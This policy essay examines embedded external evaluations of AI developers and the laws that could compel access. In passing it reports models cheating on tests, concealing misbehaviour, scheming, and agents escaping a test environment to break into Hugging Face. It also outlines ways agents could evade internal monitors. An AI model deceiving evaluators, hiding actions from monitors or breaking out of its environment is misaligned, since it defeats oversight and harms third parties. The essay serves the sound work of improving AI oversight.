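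METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only to check for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

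METR had seen the model cheat on tests, and OpenAI had reported cases of it concealing misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports fairly obvious misconduct would probably notice worse. If a later model misbehaves less, training may have made it more honest or taught it to avoid detection. METR says that evaluators cannot determine which from a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

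Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar argument about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. In one training run of OpenAI's o3 that they cite, the rate at which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who received only the final checkpoint would not have seen that rise.

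Apollo wants outsiders to conduct "training-run assessments", which could cover intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard. But its basic point is hard to dispute, since evaluators cannot test a checkpoint they never receive.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, are more concerned with how developers use their own models. AI companies run models as agents that write code and carry out experiments with little supervision. The danger from an agent depends on which systems it can reach, what permissions it has and whether anyone is monitoring it. An evaluator who tests the model through an API can't see any of these things.

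### The first pilots inside the companies

In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

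Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by the time METR announced the exercise, and none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's published sabotage risk report. But METR (2026) did not publish its detailed findings. It gave its 26-page report to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version.

OpenAI let evaluators on site in July, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigated for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI agreed to further visits when they had more questions. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The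 material was too much for people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed.

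These pilots are good evidence that brief access to internal systems can reveal faults outsiders would miss, but weaker evidence of accountability, because the companies had so much control over what anyone else learned.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too.

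### What Anthropic gave METR

Reuters reported in October that, in negotiating terms with prospective evaluators, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to the Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

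Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

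Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are clearly better than those of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, in which OpenAI could legally have blocked a conclusion, and those of the summer pilot, in which readers could not learn what was missing.

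METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on the lowest tier's terms. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review (NDTV). This could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator in the lowest tier a reason not to annoy the company.

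### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and said they also supported its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the organisations as METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and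 conversations with researchers.

METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

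OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Each ground for refusal is reasonable on its own, but nearly everything of interest in a training run is also intellectual property, so how much Apollo sees will depend on how broadly OpenAI applies that exception.

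### Talking to staff

The two arrangements differ most over contact with employees. At OpenAI, Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff the company has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

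Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report's conclusions. The attestation rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, and an honest company might reasonably want it. But if OpenAI has not approved the engineer, Apollo must first tell OpenAI about the contact, which an employee with a complaint about their managers is unlikely to accept.

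Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, WXPR reported.

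Anthropic's encouragement to share information is more generous, but it does not guarantee private interviews. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. A company can reduce that risk by protecting staff who speak up, but evaluators will struggle to measure how much information they are missing.

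### The argument between Apollo and OpenAI

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had read the assessment's scope as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

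Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating.

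These accounts differ less than they seem to. Chen confirmed that the run is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is one part of one model's training. He and Meinke seem to disagree mainly about whether that run is a starting point or a limit. OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement is inaccurate, and neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, Infobae reports.

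The November announcement gives Meinke some support. It limited METR's first assessment to the largest reinforcement learning run but offered Apollo selected public and unreleased models. If Apollo now has material from only that run, it has less than the announcement suggested. Chen can fairly reply that "selected" left open which models Apollo would get and that the pilot has barely begun.

The narrower scope also does not fit Apollo's task very well. Records of one run could help show whether that run rewarded subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it, but not that OpenAI's other models had never attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

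*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about what it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Suppose a developer has done ten training runs, one of which taught a model to deceive its users, and evaluators who examine that run have an 80% chance of noticing. If they can examine only one run and choose it at random, they have an 8% chance of finding the problem. If there is a 50% chance that the largest run is at fault, examining that run raises their chance to 40%. The largest run is therefore a sensible place to start, but evaluators would learn little about the other nine from a clean result.

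A dated list of what Apollo asked for, what OpenAI refused and what it offered instead would do most to settle the argument, as it would in weapons inspections. The list could omit technical details and still show whether OpenAI extends access when its evaluators ask.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins. The table lists the main options for each question and compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, the most fully documented of OpenAI's four agreements.

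| Question | Main options | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; limits on agents; model alignment | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with some exclusions | All three, but selected material and approved staff |
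| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| When does it happen? | At the developer's discretion, periodically, after events, or unannounced | Throughout the team's stay | During one pilot, in two stages |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Listed categories off limits | Feasibility, security and intellectual property can justify withholding |
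| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement, a summary or a detailed report | METR's own assessments, with redactions it can dispute | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
| Who hears of serious concerns? | No formal route, a senior employee, the board or a government body | No route reported | No route reported |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company should give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to this, although it excludes model architecture, which could matter if a risk depends on how a model is built. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is closer to a fixed-term investigation.

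Escalation may be the most important gap in both. Publishing a report puts pressure on a company but can take months, and an evaluator who finds a dangerous model in use needs someone with the power to stop it that day. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee formally responsible for responding, taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and taking the worst cases to a government. Anthropic and OpenAI could set up the first two steps without waiting for a law.

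### How much confidence the access can support

Brundage and colleagues ask how much an outsider can conclude from an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which require progressively more time and access. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
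| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, more of the system, staff across several functions | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; secure records from the hardware up, with short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

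The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation fits AAL-1. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo provides much of the access needed for AAL-2, including checkpoints, internal records and some staff, but AAL-2 also requires a broader look at the company's practices. Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to meet most of AAL-2, and it gives METR an ongoing presence, which is a feature of AAL-3. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see everything and is the only evaluator with this access. These placements are provisional because METR may learn things in practice that the formal terms do not guarantee.

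In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. By that standard, both companies have made real progress within a year. But auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced company or state determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible when they wrote, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if investment began soon.

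The present arrangements can therefore catch carelessness and overconfidence much more reliably than fraud. An embedded team makes fraud harder because more employees would have to keep the secret from it. But a company could still run a forbidden experiment on computers the team does not know about, and neither agreement is known to give evaluators the compute records they would need to notice.

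Several employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper, and some of its other authors also worked on the GovAI paper. The two frameworks are therefore not independent of each other or of the organisations that would carry out the audits. This doesn't make their standards wrong, and so far the standards are stricter than the terms of access their authors' employers have accepted.

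### Who chooses, who pays and how many people

Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its findings without being asked to. The Gujarat trial removed this weakness by assigning auditors at random. Few organisations can do AI evaluations, so a lottery would have few candidates for now, but a body other than the company could still choose the evaluator.

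METR's record is some evidence against the fear that evaluators who criticize a company will lose access. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. One case cannot show that criticism is safe for smaller or less well-known evaluators. Apollo's public complaint will provide another test, because OpenAI must decide whether to extend Apollo's access.

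Money creates a similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to have diverse sources of revenue, and at AAL-3 they would forbid payment by the audited company. Apollo Research's published norms exclude staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. This deals with an employee who owns shares, but not with an evaluator that depends on a client's fees. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because a possible buyer is an uncomfortable subject for an independent assessment. Mowshowitz notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned the idea down. He leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives.

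Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. The concern is plausible, since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. These measures are preferable to keeping relevant systems off limits because they would protect the company without limiting what the evaluator can examine.

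Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its plan to the resident examiners at large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people working for four months, as Apollo plans, have about 500 working days between them, compared with about 15 in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. That is enough to investigate a few questions properly, but Krell is right that it would not cover a whole company, so a useful report will have to list what the team did not examine.

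### What has come of it so far

Neither of the longer arrangements appears to have produced a public assessment by early December 2026. The published record consists mainly of METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and accounts of the two monitoring pilots. SecureBio has also published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

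The evaluators' findings have changed some engineering decisions. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses that METR found in March. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability from the summer pilot that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to CNA. A second visit to test the fixes would take little work compared with the original search.

There is no clear public case of an embedded evaluator's finding delaying a release or stopping a training run. OpenAI did slow its model development for a time after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack alone was reason enough to do so. METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, so the evaluation did not test how OpenAI would respond to a disagreement. There is also no public sign that METR's criticism in May changed Anthropic's plans for a model.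 Apollo's two reports may give OpenAI a harder choice, but neither organization has announced a date for them.

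## What can the law compel when an AI developer refuses access?

Apollo could complain publicly about what OpenAI withheld, but it had no legal right to see the material. Governments have begun to pass disclosure and access laws, which differ greatly in strength. A duty to publish requires a developer to write its own account of its safety practices. A duty to hire an auditor adds an outside check on that account, but the developer usually picks and pays the auditor. A public power to inspect lets officials demand the evidence themselves.

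California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish information, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The European Union is the only one of the four that can demand access to a model over its developer's objection. That power mainly covers models already on the market, so none of the four has a clear right to examine a training run in progress.

### What the EU can demand

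The AI Act applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including American developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer how it trained and tested a model, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The developer doesn't choose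 these evaluators, which avoids the main weakness of Gujarat's old audits. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices. The AI Office does have the powers of a product-safety authority, including unannounced visits to business premises, over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. But its staff could not use these powers in San Francisco without American consent.

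### A refusal, from first request to fine

If the AI Office suspects that a developer offering a model in Europe skipped some tests for cyberattack risks, it can ask for the test records and set a deadline. It can do this through a simple request or a formal decision, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In EU competition cases, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can fine a company for not answering only after it has issued a formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, though the Commission may still prefer to issue a decision before it seeks a fine.

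The developer sends some records but leaves out the important results. The AI Office consults a board of national representatives, appoints experts and requests access to the model, stating its reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. The developer refuses, citing trade secrets. Officials must keep these secrets confidential, but the Act does not list them as a reason to refuse access.

The Commission then sends the developer its preliminary findings and hears the developer's reply. If it concludes that the developer refused intentionally or negligently, it can fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the maximum is €600 million. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

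The Commission may fine the developer and still not have the test results. Its strongest remaining threat is to restrict the model's sale in Europe, which could cost the developer much more than the fine. The threat to delist Chinese companies works in the same way. However, the Commission might struggle to justify a restriction based on a refusal alone, because without access it would have little evidence that the model was dangerous.

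The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as the maximum for the violation that access might reveal. In the inspection game, a violator does better to admit inspectors when the penalty for refusing exceeds d(g + F), where d is the chance that inspection exposes the violation, g is the violation's value to the violator, and F is the fine for it. If both penalties are 3% of turnover and an evaluation has a 40% chance of exposing the violation, the developer does better to grant access unless the violation is worth more than 4.5% of turnover. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the Commission will fine it for refusing, that threshold falls to 0.75%. The developer's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it expects to be fined, although these calculations leave out the possible loss of the European market.

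### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The two companies had volunteered documents after their agents broke into other organisations, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

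On 6 November the office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Part of the difficulty is that lawyers disagree about which incidents a developer must report. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

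The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, so nobody has tested what happens after a refusal. A case could worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. That could make the Commission hesitate, as the trade truce made the United States hesitate over Chinese chip buyers.

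Virkkunen said developers of very capable models must use external testers, while KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* calls this only a recommendation. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do so internally. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

### Three American states

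California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework, but the law gives no official a right to examine a model.

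A developer can meet a duty to publish without revealing much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company says it meets the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. It covers released models, but internal use only in some cases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further. Anthropic likewise has separate documents for California's SB 53 and its own policy, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

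New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and the amount of the EU's maximum fine in about 11 days.

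Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. KPBS reported that no law required outside evaluation, which was true of the laws then in force. The Illinois requirement should stop developers from going without an auditor. It will do less to stop a developer from hiring one and then withholding files, unless the auditor reports this and the state acts.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and given developers some protection against lawsuits, so a developer that refused would have forgone that protection but not faced a fine. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. That could make auditors more honest, but it would not require developers to give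 them access.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text.

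Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). A signatory therefore chooses its own evaluator, decides what that evaluator sees and faces no stated penalty for ending the arrangement. Regulators might pursue a signatory for deceiving the public if it falsely claimed to have an evaluator, but that would not punish it for refusing access.

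### Bills in Congress

Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would audit the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws about AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require annual audits of large developers, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by the newsletter writer amuse. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's published framework was adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The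 bill would also allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants government staff to review the most advanced models instead.

OpenAI has proposed mandatory pre-release evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI's capacity would then limit how effective the requirement is. If CAISI could finish 10 evaluations a year and developers released 15 models, five would be released without evaluation.

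In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report within 72 hours any imminent danger that threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt its development or use. The bill would also override state rules on third-party audits (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*), probably including those in Illinois.

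The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so the company has a direct interest in who can suspend a model. The episode also shows that the government doesn't need a frontier AI law to make an American developer withdraw a model, although forcing a withdrawal is different from inspecting the model.

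Dario Amodei asked for much more on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describes them in detail. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model and again before using it internally. A government agency, or a third party it authorised, would test models and audit companies, and officials could halt training, internal use or release. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and meet safety standards that rose with a model's abilities. States could pass stricter laws.

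Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of these ideas but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted, the October draft, did not try to implement them. He said Anthropic should be judged by its actions (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). A bill containing Amodei's five principles would be a fair test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

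A strong bill would be hard to pass. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would also need 11 Republican senators in total and up to 40 Republican representatives.

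### Which powers reach a training run

The EU AI Act comes closest to compelling access before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers normally know this from their plans before training ends, so officials learn that the run exists. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

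A Commission official said that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On this reading, the AI Office could inspect only after the harm had reached the market, and some lawyers dispute that the rules would apply even then.

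| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer | Reach during training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and experts it appoints | Notice of a large run; access disputed |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Nobody; officials receive documents | No right to inspect a run |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Independent auditor | Annual audit, not a public power over a run |
| White House Accord | Evaluator the company works with | Company monitors its own runs |
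| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Covers models used internally |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators | Court order needed to suspend a model |
| Amodei's November principles | Government or authorised third party | Officials could halt a run |

The process is also slow. Almost eleven weeks passed between the AI Office's first requests and its November questions, long enough for the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example to complete two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. A request for records can still work after the runs end, but only if the developer has kept its checkpoints and logs.

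### The case for each approach

Voluntary access can begin quickly. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR about five weeks after Amodei promised to admit evaluators, whereas the AI Office gained its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act became law. Companies can also choose from the few people able to do the work. KPBS reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR there were only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A developer will also probably reveal more secrets to a small team it trusts, working on company laptops, than to officials who might use the material in a case against it.

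But the company also sets the terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to evaluate its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator in that position can refuse the work or publish its complaints, but it cannot force the company to allow more time.

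Compulsion matters most after an unwelcome finding, when a company has the strongest reason to narrow an evaluator's access or let the agreement lapse. A law can prevent both. It can also cover developers that never volunteered, which probably include some of those with the most to hide. Gujarat's audit reform similarly reached the dirtiest plants.

Access compelled by law can still be shallow. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that reviewing models one by one could give dangerous development "a stamp of approval", because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. That objection applies equally to voluntary evaluations and is a reason to limit what any evaluator certifies.

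Compelled access can have some of the same advantages as voluntary access. A regulator with the power to use outside experts, as the Commission has, can appoint evaluators from the same small group of specialists and have them work on the developer's own equipment. Matching the speed of voluntary access is harder, because a company that objects can go to court. A law could reduce that delay by requiring developers to keep checkpoints, logs and test results while the dispute continues.
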